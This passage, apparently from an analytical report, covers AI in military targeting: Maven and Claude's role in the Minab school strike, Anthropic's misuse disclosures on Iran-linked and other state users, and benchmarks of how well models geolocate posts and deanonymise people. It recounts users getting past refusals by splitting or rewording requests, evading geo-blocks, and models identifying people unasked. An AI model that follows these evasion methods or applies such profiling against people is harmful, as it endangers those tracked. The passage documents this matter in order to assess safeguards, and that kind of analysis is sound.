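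A user who selects a target in Maven gets a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. The Washington Post reported that Maven also suggested targets in planning for Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

A separate Palantir product connects large language models to the system. Until at least the spring of 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude, which the military kept using in Iran after President Trump had ordered agencies to phase it out. Analysts can ask the model questions in ordinary English, and it reads documents they upload and looks for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, says language models raised the number of targets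 the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. She also says people are becoming less able to cross-check the results, according to GZERO Media (2026).

Accounts differ on Claude's part in choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same work. If a model summarises the files on 2,000 sites and helps officers rank them, it influences the target list without discovering any of the sites.

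None of these descriptions mentions public websites or business directories among Maven's sources, though "documents" could cover almost anything. So Maven may never have received the school's website, even though officials praise the system for bringing everything together. The website could have been in Claude's training data, but a model is unlikely to retain the details of one small site, and there is no report that anyone asked Claude about the building.

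### Whether AI contributed to the mistake

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 18 March, cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. They said the base would have been on a list that analysts had built over decades, and that analysts had missed both the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this one had been in the same place for years. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, and that an internet search could have prevented it. A week earlier, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause.

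Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at CENTCOM expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab.

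Erfan, who summarised Bloomberg's findings, writes a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, and the headline's claim that the Pentagon "blames AI" is stronger than the findings. But a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), also describes the misplaced expectation.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that people have missed. The addition suggests that Palantir thought such a check was possible and that customers would want it, though it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective.

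The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People classified the building as military before Maven existed, but overreliance on AI may explain why nobody noticed the old classification in 2026. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on that question because its sources included officials involved in the review, while Semafor's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. However, both outlets' sources were anonymous, and an official may find it easier to blame a contractor's software than a colleague.

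It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. A slower campaign might not have reached the building on a school day, or might have given someone time to look at it again. But staff had already reviewed the building several times, presumably under less pressure, and left its entry unchanged. The former official who told The Washington Post that the site was probably on an old list also warned against assuming that AI was involved. Removing Maven might well have changed nothing in Minab, but a version that compared the DIA's label with the 2019 note, or with a public map, would probably have flagged the school.

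According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), systems like Maven already include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. This is hard to reconcile with Palantir's reply. The function may have existed but not been set up properly by CENTCOM, or the staff may have been counting on something the software could not do. The unpublished report may show which explanation is correct.

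### Whether checking public sources is a feasible precaution

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a school is being used for military purposes must also presume that it is not. This presumption would not have helped much in Minab, because the people preparing the strike apparently had no doubt.

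Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the US clearly failed to take all feasible precautions and that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Such a failure is a war crime only if it involved criminal intent or, on Human Rights Watch's reading, recklessness. The Asser Institute considers the failure so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it could be evidence of either. That seems premature while the public does not know who checked what.

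Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. The software would compare each target's label with information about that location from maps, directories and websites, and pass any mismatch to a person. This would take little work. If the check flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the reviews would take 25 hours, which five analysts could finish in an afternoon.

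Secrecy is a serious objection to checking targets online. If the Pentagon looked up 1,000 Iranian addresses on a commercial website the day before an attack, the company, and anyone spying on it, could learn where the bombs would fall. The military could avoid this by downloading maps and directories for the whole country in advance and searching its own copy. The copy would become outdated, but in Minab even one several years old would have been enough to identify the school.

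Another objection is that Iran could protect a missile store by listing it online as a primary school, and states do publish false material to mislead analysts. But a flag would only require an analyst to check the site. If the analyst found no playground, no children and lorries arriving at night, the site could stay on the target list.

Complacency is harder to prevent. Many schools and clinics have no website, and a place may be missing from a map only because nobody added it. If officers treat the absence of a flag as clearance, the check could make strikes on these places more likely. CENTCOM staff reportedly made a similar mistake when they relied on Maven to point out stale data. The software would have to show "no public information found" separately from "public information agrees", and officers would have to remember the difference on a day with 1,000 targets.

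Lack of time is a weak reason for skipping the check on the school, though it would be a good one if the target had appeared suddenly. The school was a fixed building that had probably been on a target list for years. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began, so the speed of the opening attack was partly their own decision.

For fixed targets chosen in advance, a check of public maps and websites now seems feasible for a military as well equipped as that of the United States. It arguably was in February 2026 too, since an analyst could have done it with a web browser and no new software. No treaty mentions such a check, and a court would ask what the officers reasonably knew and had time to do. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, from which the system grew, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify the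 accuracy of its intelligence.

If armed forces adopted the check, publishing a web page would protect a school or clinic more reliably than it does now, and people in a war zone would have a stronger reason to keep such pages online.

### The strike in Iraq and the missing record of AI use

Investigators can establish what AI contributed to a strike only if someone recorded its use. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. He was killed on the night of 2 February 2024, when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg the same month that computer vision had helped identify targets.

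The Defense Department accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When the journalists asked about AI, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

The two statements are compatible only if the first means very little, because a file that never records the use of AI will contain no indication of it, whether or not anyone used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. AI may therefore have helped to select the target that night, but this is unproven. The question matters beyond this one death because Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in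 desert like that of western Iraq. Without a record of which strikes used it, the military cannot tell whether those strikes kill more civilians than others.

Witnesses raised the same problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

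A useful log could record whether software suggested the target, which sources the reviewer opened, how old those sources were and how long the review took. It would not have to explain how the model works internally. For Minab, such a log would show whether anyone looked at an image of the playground before approving the strike. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products, so part of this record exists when a product leaves the agency, but someone would have to copy it into the file on the strike.

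## Iran-linked users who compiled targeting material with a commercial model

A user linked to Iran had Claude help compile material on American ships and sailors, while American officers were using Claude inside Maven to work through targets in Iran. Anthropic disclosed the user's case on 10 September 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page report on users it caught and banned between December 2025 and August 2026. The case fills only a few paragraphs. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic could see some of the work and cut the user off. The report is therefore also unusually detailed evidence of what a developer's enforcement can achieve.

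### The naval handbooks

The user, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30005, had Claude help write a program that gathered public data on US naval forces in the region. The results went into what Anthropic calls "targeting handbooks". The material came from four kinds of source:

- captions on public military photographs, which gave the names of US personnel
- identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast through their transponders
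- commercial satellite imagery, for which the user had search scripts
- websites that reveal US naval movements, which the user listed

The user also catalogued known security flaws in shipboard equipment, such as satellite terminals and industrial controls. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, points out that much of the underlying information was already public, and that Claude helped automate collecting, analysing and packaging it.

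Anthropic describes the user only as having an Iranian "nexus". The same account was also used to develop software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. This makes a state employee or contractor much more likely than a hobbyist, but it doesn't show whether any agency wanted the handbooks, or which one. The headlines *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) and *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals* (The Jerusalem Post) go further than the evidence by naming the Iranian state as the user. Schuler is more careful, and notes that Anthropic identified neither the user nor the ships, bases or operating areas involved.

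Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and has an interest in looking vigilant. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish and calls them notable and novel rather than typical, so they don't show how common such use is. But the company had little to gain from announcing that its product had helped an enemy of the United States, and its admissions about failed safeguards are more credible because they are embarrassing. Outsiders can partly check some of the other cases. For example, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had already described a surveillance product in 2023 much like one that a banned user was building. The naval case has no such outside support, and Anthropic's account includes neither the handbooks nor the user's requests.

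### Whether the handbooks served an attack

No public evidence shows that anyone used the handbooks in an attack. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone did, and Anthropic's account of the case mentions no attack. IANS also reports that Iranian forces had recently attacked American destroyers and the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. The US government said these attacks caused damage but no American casualties.

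The attacks are weak evidence that Iran used the handbooks. Iran was at war with the United States and had reason to attack its ships with or without them, and the headquarters in Bahrain is a well-known fixed site. Anthropic doesn't say when the user compiled the handbooks, so some of the attacks may have come first.

A handbook of this kind would also be of limited use against a ship at sea, because positions from public sources may be hours or days old and a warship can switch off its transponder. It would probably help more with recognising ships and learning which were in the region than with following one closely enough to hit it, which requires the attacker's own sensors or a partner's.

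"Targeting" might refer to hacking rather than missiles, since known flaws in satellite terminals and a list of sailors' names are both useful to hackers. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes Iranian hackers who had ChatGPT translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian, and others who gave Google's Gemini a target's biography so that it could devise a persona the target would answer. Anthropic placed the naval case among its surveillance cases, not in its chapter on conventional weapons. The personnel roster was plausibly for phishing and the transponder identifiers for the armed forces, but Anthropic's account is not enough to confirm this.

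*Anthropic report* (Schuler, IANS and Basu, 2026) quotes no American official on the case. Anthropic says it shared its findings with government authorities. The closest thing to official comment is Admiral Cooper's July warning about troops' and journalists' footage, which concerned a different practice.

Outside experts mostly describe AI as making existing work faster. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, concluded in July that AI had very likely accelerated what Iran could already do rather than given it new abilities. It also found that nobody had independently confirmed Iran's use of AI on the battlefield. The naval case doesn't confirm it either, because it is evidence only of preparation. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports the more worried view in its title. The two assessments are compatible, since Iranian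 analysts may now do much faster what they could always do by hand.

### Profiles of people in Israel and the diaspora

Another Iran-linked user, GTG-30004, built an automated system with Claude that used open sources to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, both inside and outside government. According to Anthropic, the user already had a list of targets and the system added information to it, so Claude sped up research on people who had already been chosen. Anthropic doesn't say who drew up the list or why.

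A profile can help someone hack, recruit, intimidate or kill a person, but only some of these uses would make it a targeting input in the military sense. The user was also disguising malware and had modified a tool that steals passwords, so hacking is perhaps the best guess at the profiles' purpose. But anyone else who obtained them could read them just as easily.

Other users in the report worked similarly. A unit linked to Iran's security agencies analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A user aligned with the Chinese government had Claude turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into profiles of people who might inform on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The user looked for signs of debt or disillusionment, and for relatives still in Xinjiang who could be used as leverage. Some of those groups may have been private,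 so the messages may not all have been public. A Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to download material from sources including public US military and government websites.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. That may be true of the groups they target, but cheaper surveillance probably changes how many people in each group they reach. An intelligence service will tend to reserve profiles for important people if each one takes an analyst a day, but it can also profile the secretary of a synagogue if each takes a few minutes. Anthropic also found in its own tests that models were improving at simulated intelligence work, such as finding people from fragments of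 information.

### Detection and bans

Anthropic found many of the cases through automated detection and its own investigations, and others after tips, including one from OpenAI. It doesn't say how it found the naval user, how long the work had gone on, or whether Claude refused any of the requests. It is therefore unclear how many of the handbooks the user had finished before the ban.

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but several operators got round the block with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Criminals elsewhere used access keys stolen from paying customers, so their activity looked like the customers' own. Some intermediaries have agreements under which their users' requests aren't stored, which leaves Anthropic much less to investigate. None of these users was bound by a negotiated government contract like the one in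 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had asked the company in February to drop certain limits, as The Jerusalem Post notes.

Banning an account does not necessarily stop the person behind it. One user in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. In May Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Anthropic has not reported that the naval user returned, but they might be hard to recognise if they were careful.

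Even a ban that keeps a user out does not remove what the user has already made. If the naval user's program needed Claude each time it ran, the ban would have broken it until the user connected another model. If Claude only helped write the program, it could run without Claude indefinitely. The finished handbooks would remain either way, although the lists of personnel would go out of date as sailors changed posts.

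### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals, which act before any harm is done, were most effective against openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian user tracked as GTG-30006, who was building phishing pages and malware to target people in Iran. Anthropic admits that its safeguards did less well when the user split the work into smaller tasks that looked like ordinary web development. Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from the two Iranian security units, but complied with many of their requests to build surveillance software.

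In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused when a Russian-speaking propagandist asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The user switched to claims from anonymous sources. False accusations of this kind are themselves targeting input, and the refusal seems to have kept those names out of that text.

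Work with public data is especially easy to split into harmless-looking parts because most of the parts are harmless on their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job takes 20 requests and a safeguard has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one is then about 64%. If the safeguard only refuses the requests it catches, the user can reword them and carry on. But if a catch also leads someone to review the whole account, there is a fairly good chance of uncovering the project.

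Reviewing accounts would catch many innocent people. If the same safeguard wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, about 18% of ordinary users who make 20 requests will be flagged at least once. Nobody could investigate that many accounts properly, and a stricter safeguard would flag more. Ship-spotters, insurers, journalists and the navy's own security staff all have reasons to list websites that reveal ship movements. Airwars' work to identify the dead in Minab looks a lot like profiling. A rule that blocked every such request would also block requests from people who investigate strikes.

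Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate programs that screen traffic for particular subjects and can block it. It recently added a set for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These would probably have missed much of the naval work, since reading photo captions involves neither explosives nor weapons development. Anthropic similarly notes that when a Russian user was buying goods for defence customers, each request for a price quote or a list of suppliers looked mundane.

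Classifiers are more effective when the dangerous material is distinctive. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked the work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited help. The covert platform for virologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Basu takes this as a reminder that one company's safety rules have limited effect. Targeting work is hard to screen for because its subject matter is ordinary, and users who are blocked can turn to other models that can do it.

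### The platform in Mali

The limits of a ban are clearest in a case from Mali, which involves intercepted data rather than public text. One consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the dossier component stopped requiring one at the consultant's request.

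Anthropic banned the consultant and says that this disrupted the design work but not the deployment. The platform runs on the service's own premises with local models, so it does not need Claude. Anthropic's wording suggests that Claude only helped to build the platform and was never part of the running system, although Axios writes that the government "ultimately" deployed it using other models, which could suggest a switch after the ban. If Claude only helped to build it, an earlier ban might have delayed Lakana 360 or left it with more faults, but a later one could only stop Claude from helping with repairs and new features.

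Other users had also prepared to work without Claude. A cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets had built simulation tools that run offline. A Chinese user had connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. The software ranked radars and missile batteries for attack, and its default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. Klein told Axios that some users moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble.

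How much a banned user loses by switching to another model depends on how good the replacement is. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's most capable models. A replacement therefore doesn't have to match the best model on the market, and for collecting captions and filling in profiles it may not have to be very good. The ban may still set the user back some weeks and lower the quality of the work.

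When a user leaves, Anthropic also loses the ability to see what they are doing. Basu describes AI companies as becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies", because they can see hostile projects while people are still building them. Anthropic could warn the US government about the naval handbooks only because someone had compiled them with a model on servers it could monitor. If the user had run an open-weight model at home, the navy might not have heard about the handbooks. This is an argument for watching some users before banning them, though a company that did so would be knowingly helping them in the meantime.

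## Tests of how well models locate and identify people from their posts

The naval handbooks are evidence that someone wanted a model's help with targeting material, but they don't show how good the help was. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same day, tests how well models perform the first two steps of the kill chain: finding people of interest among many accounts, and fixing their locations.

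Anthropic tested four of its own models, of which Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are the most capable and Sonnet 5 the least. It also tested open-weight models from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. The company has an interest in the results, because it uses them to argue for more caution about open weights and for protecting democracies' lead in computing power. But its own models performed best, which is awkward to report about a commercial product, and outside researchers have found similar results with other companies' models.

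### Photographs

The photo test used 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread across the continents. Their owners had tagged them with precise coordinates, which Anthropic hid from the models. Anthropic left out pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and gave the models no search engine or other tools. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on tweets.

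| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: placed within 1 km | Tweets: median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

The photo test uses pictures that people posted online. Models locate them using knowledge from training, much of it on what other people put online. One photograph showed a pub called the Stag's Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand and guessed Melbourne and Wellington, respectively.

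A model might also have seen some of these photographs, with their locations, in training. To check this, Anthropic ran another test on pictures from after the models' training data ended, and the results followed a similar pattern. Recall of particular photographs is therefore unlikely to explain much of the accuracy.

Anthropic compared the models with people using figures from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View scene is. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) had recorded players' errors over 458 matches against the paper's own geolocation program. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01% of players and 1,714 km for players in the much weaker Gold Division. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs.

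That may be true, but the comparison is rough. The players could look around and move along the street, whereas the models saw a single frame. On the other hand, GeoGuessr rounds get harder as a match goes on, which raises the players' errors, and Flickr photos probably show famous sights more often than Street View images do. The ranking of the models is better evidence because they all saw the same pictures.

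Specialised programs reached this level earlier. Haas and colleagues' program for Street View beat a leading professional in all six games. A second program, trained on more than four million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia, had a median error of 383 km on another set of Flickr photographs, about the same as Kimi K3's in Anthropic's test. Armed forces had been interested for some time, and Haas and colleagues believed theirs was the first leading paper on the subject in five years without military funding. A general-purpose model that anyone can rent or download now does as well as the specialised program did, or better.

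Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Where or Who?*. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.2%, close to the figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 5. The main finding is that specialised systems, which compare a new picture with a large reference collection, were partly recognising the photographer. Three quarters of the test pictures came from people who also had pictures in that collection. When the researchers removed those people's pictures from the collection, the best system placed 12% of the test pictures within a kilometre, compared with 25% when they removed the same number of pictures at random.

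The general-purpose models did not use a reference collection, but their training data may include other photographs by the same people. Anthropic's check with newer photographs would not rule this out if those people had been posting for years.

In 568 cases, a simple matching system paired a photograph with another by the same person, and its answer was within a kilometre 78% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues made it use the best match from anyone else, the figure fell to 5%. Relying on matches from the same person is a flaw in a benchmark, but it would be useful to an analyst. Location-tagged holiday pictures reveal little, but a soldier who once tagged a picture at the base may have revealed where later, untagged pictures were taken.

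The median error doesn't show how bad the worst guesses are. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that the best model it tested, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 85% of pictures but the right city for only 14%, with a mean error of 681 km. Across the models, mean errors were far higher than medians because some guesses were completely wrong. In a war, these large errors are less dangerous than smaller ones, because an analyst who knows that a picture comes from Ukraine can throw out a guess in Canada but may not notice that a guess is in the wrong Ukrainian village.

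For targeting, the share of pictures placed within a kilometre is a more useful measure than the median error. Someone who can choose among thousands of pictures needs only a few good locations, provided there is some way to tell which are good. The open-weight model Kimi K3 had a median error more than twice that of Opus 5, the best model, but placed almost as many pictures within a kilometre.

### A week of tweets

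In its text test, Anthropic had models infer where people live from their writing alone. The test used GeoText, a collection of tweets with coordinates that Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues introduced in *A Latent Variable Model for Geographic Lexical Variation* (2010) to study how vocabulary differs between regions. Anthropic defined a user's home as the small area from which they sent the largest share of their messages. That left 1,697 users, and the models received a week of posts from each.

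The models' median errors ranged from 20 to 31 km. The open-weight GLM 5.2 and Sonnet 5 both had a median error of 31 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. The best method that Eisenstein and colleagues tried in 2010 had a median error of 494 km, on a slightly different version of the task and without a search engine. An error of 20 km is usually small enough to identify the city but not the neighbourhood.

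Researchers have been able to download GeoText for 16 years, so the models could have learned the answers in training. Anthropic tested for this by giving each model only the pseudonyms of 185 users, without their posts. A model that had memorised the dataset could still have located these users, but the median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from guessing New York every time. This test would not detect a model that remembered a particular tweet and its coordinates without the pseudonym, but it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the models' results. Anthropic also blocked searches that contained a pseudonym or copied the words of a post.

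At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic looked at how:

- 95 had mentioned a hall of residence, a named venue, a street or something similar.
- 17 gave themselves away less directly, through slang, local television, transit lines or sports teams.
- 23 were probably lucky guesses, where the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live near it.

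Without the lucky guesses, the figure is nearer 7%. That is low for finding one particular person, but a military unit has many members, and one careless account may be enough to locate them all. If 50 soldiers at a base posted as freely as these users did, and each had an independent 7% chance of revealing the location, the chance that at least one would reveal it is about 97%. The attacker would still have to work out which of the 50 guesses were right, and most armies tell soldiers not to post like this.

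The search tool helped less than one might expect. Kimi K3 used it for only 57% of users, while the Claude models used it for more than 99%, but Kimi K3 was only about 6 km less accurate than the best Claude model. Anthropic takes the narrow range of results as a sign that the underlying ability is now common.

The models often tried to locate users by identifying them. One user's memorial to a grandmother included her surname, and two models searched for it in surname or genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were about 90 km from the user's home. Anthropic thinks models with unrestricted search and several attempts would do better, but it is wary of testing this.

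A person's friends can be a better clue to where they live than the text they post. *Geotagging One Hundred Million Twitter Accounts with Total Variation Minimization* (2014) used no language model and estimated the locations of about 102 million accounts from their friends' locations, with a median error of 6.33 km. But this method needs data on who is connected to whom across much of the network, while a language model can work from one person's posts.

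### Accounts that belong to the same person

Anthropic also tested whether models could tell which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person. A model wrote all the posts, which were set in two fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and Anthropic used them to build 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty. It scored the results with F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of real links that the model finds. Perfect scores were probably impossible because some accounts contained too little evidence.

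Mythos Preview came closest to the best possible score at every difficulty level. Kimi K3 matched the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the fictional people were more careful. A model that can link only careless people's accounts will therefore tend to miss the people with the most to hide, while finding many who saw no need to hide.

In a second task, the models sorted people into targets of interest, close associates of targets, and bystanders. The scores were closer together, and Kimi K3 was level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5. This task is nearer to a targeting decision than linking accounts is, because the models must judge how important people are as well as identify them. Its results are also the hardest to apply to real life. Anthropic says that the posts contained repetitive, artificial phrasing, which could make accounts easier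 to match than real ones, and it treats the results as a guide to which models are better, not to how well they would do in practice. The members of a protest movement are also civilians, not soldiers, and software that is good at finding its organisers is useful first of all to the police.

### From an account to a name

Outside researchers have gone further than Anthropic and tested deanonymisation, the linking of an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person. This work grew out of an earlier finding that models can infer personal traits from posts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for age, income, location and five other attributes. GPT-4, then the best model, got 85.5% right overall and 86% for location. In an invented example, a commuter hints at their location by complaining about a "hook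 turn", a manoeuvre made mainly in Melbourne.

"Right" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who had read the same comments, so some answers counted as right may be mistakes that both made. But unlike GPT-4, the researchers could also use search engines and see which forums people had posted in. After a commercial anonymisation tool had processed the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location was still about 55%, because dialect and context remained. Staab and colleagues found almost no memorised text in their data, so GPT-4 was mostly inferring rather than recalling posts.

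By early 2026, models could often identify people by name from their traits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had a model with web search try to identify each user. The model named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

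The researchers also tried the reverse, starting from a known person and looking for that person's account among about 89,000. Their method found 45% of the accounts at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. An intelligence service could use the same approach to look for a named officer's anonymous account.

People who link to their own LinkedIn profile make little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say that the profiles in their test were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. The identification rate for careful users is probably much lower.

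Models sometimes identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models anonymised records and a second source that named people, and asked only for ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 still connected a record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. In such cases there is no suspicious request for a model to refuse. The researchers also gave an agent 40 anonymised histories from search logs that the internet company AOL wrongly released in 2006, after removing those in which people had searched for themselves. The agent used evidence on the open web to identify ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources.

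In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) separated what models know about people from what they look up. They generated 822 interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit, and left out the names. With web search, the five best setups, including Kimi K3, named the right person in 47 to 48% of interviews. Without search, Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models did so in 15 to 28%.

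In about half of Kimi K3's successes with search, the model put the right name into a query before any search result had mentioned it. When Wen and Li reran those cases without search, it still got 81% of them right. The name came from the model's weights, and the search only confirmed it. This is one reason some researchers want personal data kept out of training. Excluding that data would not be enough by itself, since in the other half of the successes the model found the name on the web.

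These people had publicised themselves, so they are a poor guide to the average person. Rates were much lower for 1,250 real interviews with professionals about their use of AI, which Anthropic had released in anonymised form. Wen and Li verified matches for 43 of them, or 3.4%, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53. Nobody outside Anthropic has the correct answers, so models may have identified more people than the researchers could confirm. An ordinary anonymous writer's risk of being identified from a single text is probably closer to these figures than to 47%, though it rises with every further post.

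Removing names does little to protect people whom models can already identify. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, and used a standard tool to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model could still identify the interviewee in 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones was more effective, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

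Instructing the models to respect privacy lowered average accuracy to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own computers can leave the instruction out.

### How far the results apply to a war

Anthropic says its tests mostly represent finding people in large cities for further surveillance, and are less like locating a position in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield. The battlefield task is harder partly because the web contains far less about a village in Luhansk than about Chicago, so models have learned less about the village. Shelling also changes how places look. Soldiers have had more warnings about posting than Twitter users had in 2010, and the people in GeoText had left location sharing on.

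An attack also needs much greater accuracy. In these tests, a guess within a kilometre of the true location counts as a success, but a weapon aimed a kilometre from its target hits something else. The position of a vehicle may also be useless by the time anyone has read the post, whereas a home address stays useful for months.

Real analysts have advantages that the tests excluded. They know roughly where the front line is, they can compare a guess with satellite images, and they are free to search for a person's name. If a model narrows a picture's location to a few square kilometres, a drone may be able to find the exact spot.

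The documented cases also required less skill than the tests did. Sreda's photograph of the Wagner base in Popasna included a sign with a street address. A model would not need superhuman skill to read it, and 95 of the 135 people whom models located precisely in the text test had made much the same mistake. These models may be more useful to an army for reading millions of easy posts, most of which no analyst would ever open, than for solving difficult pictures.

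### Analyst labour as a protection

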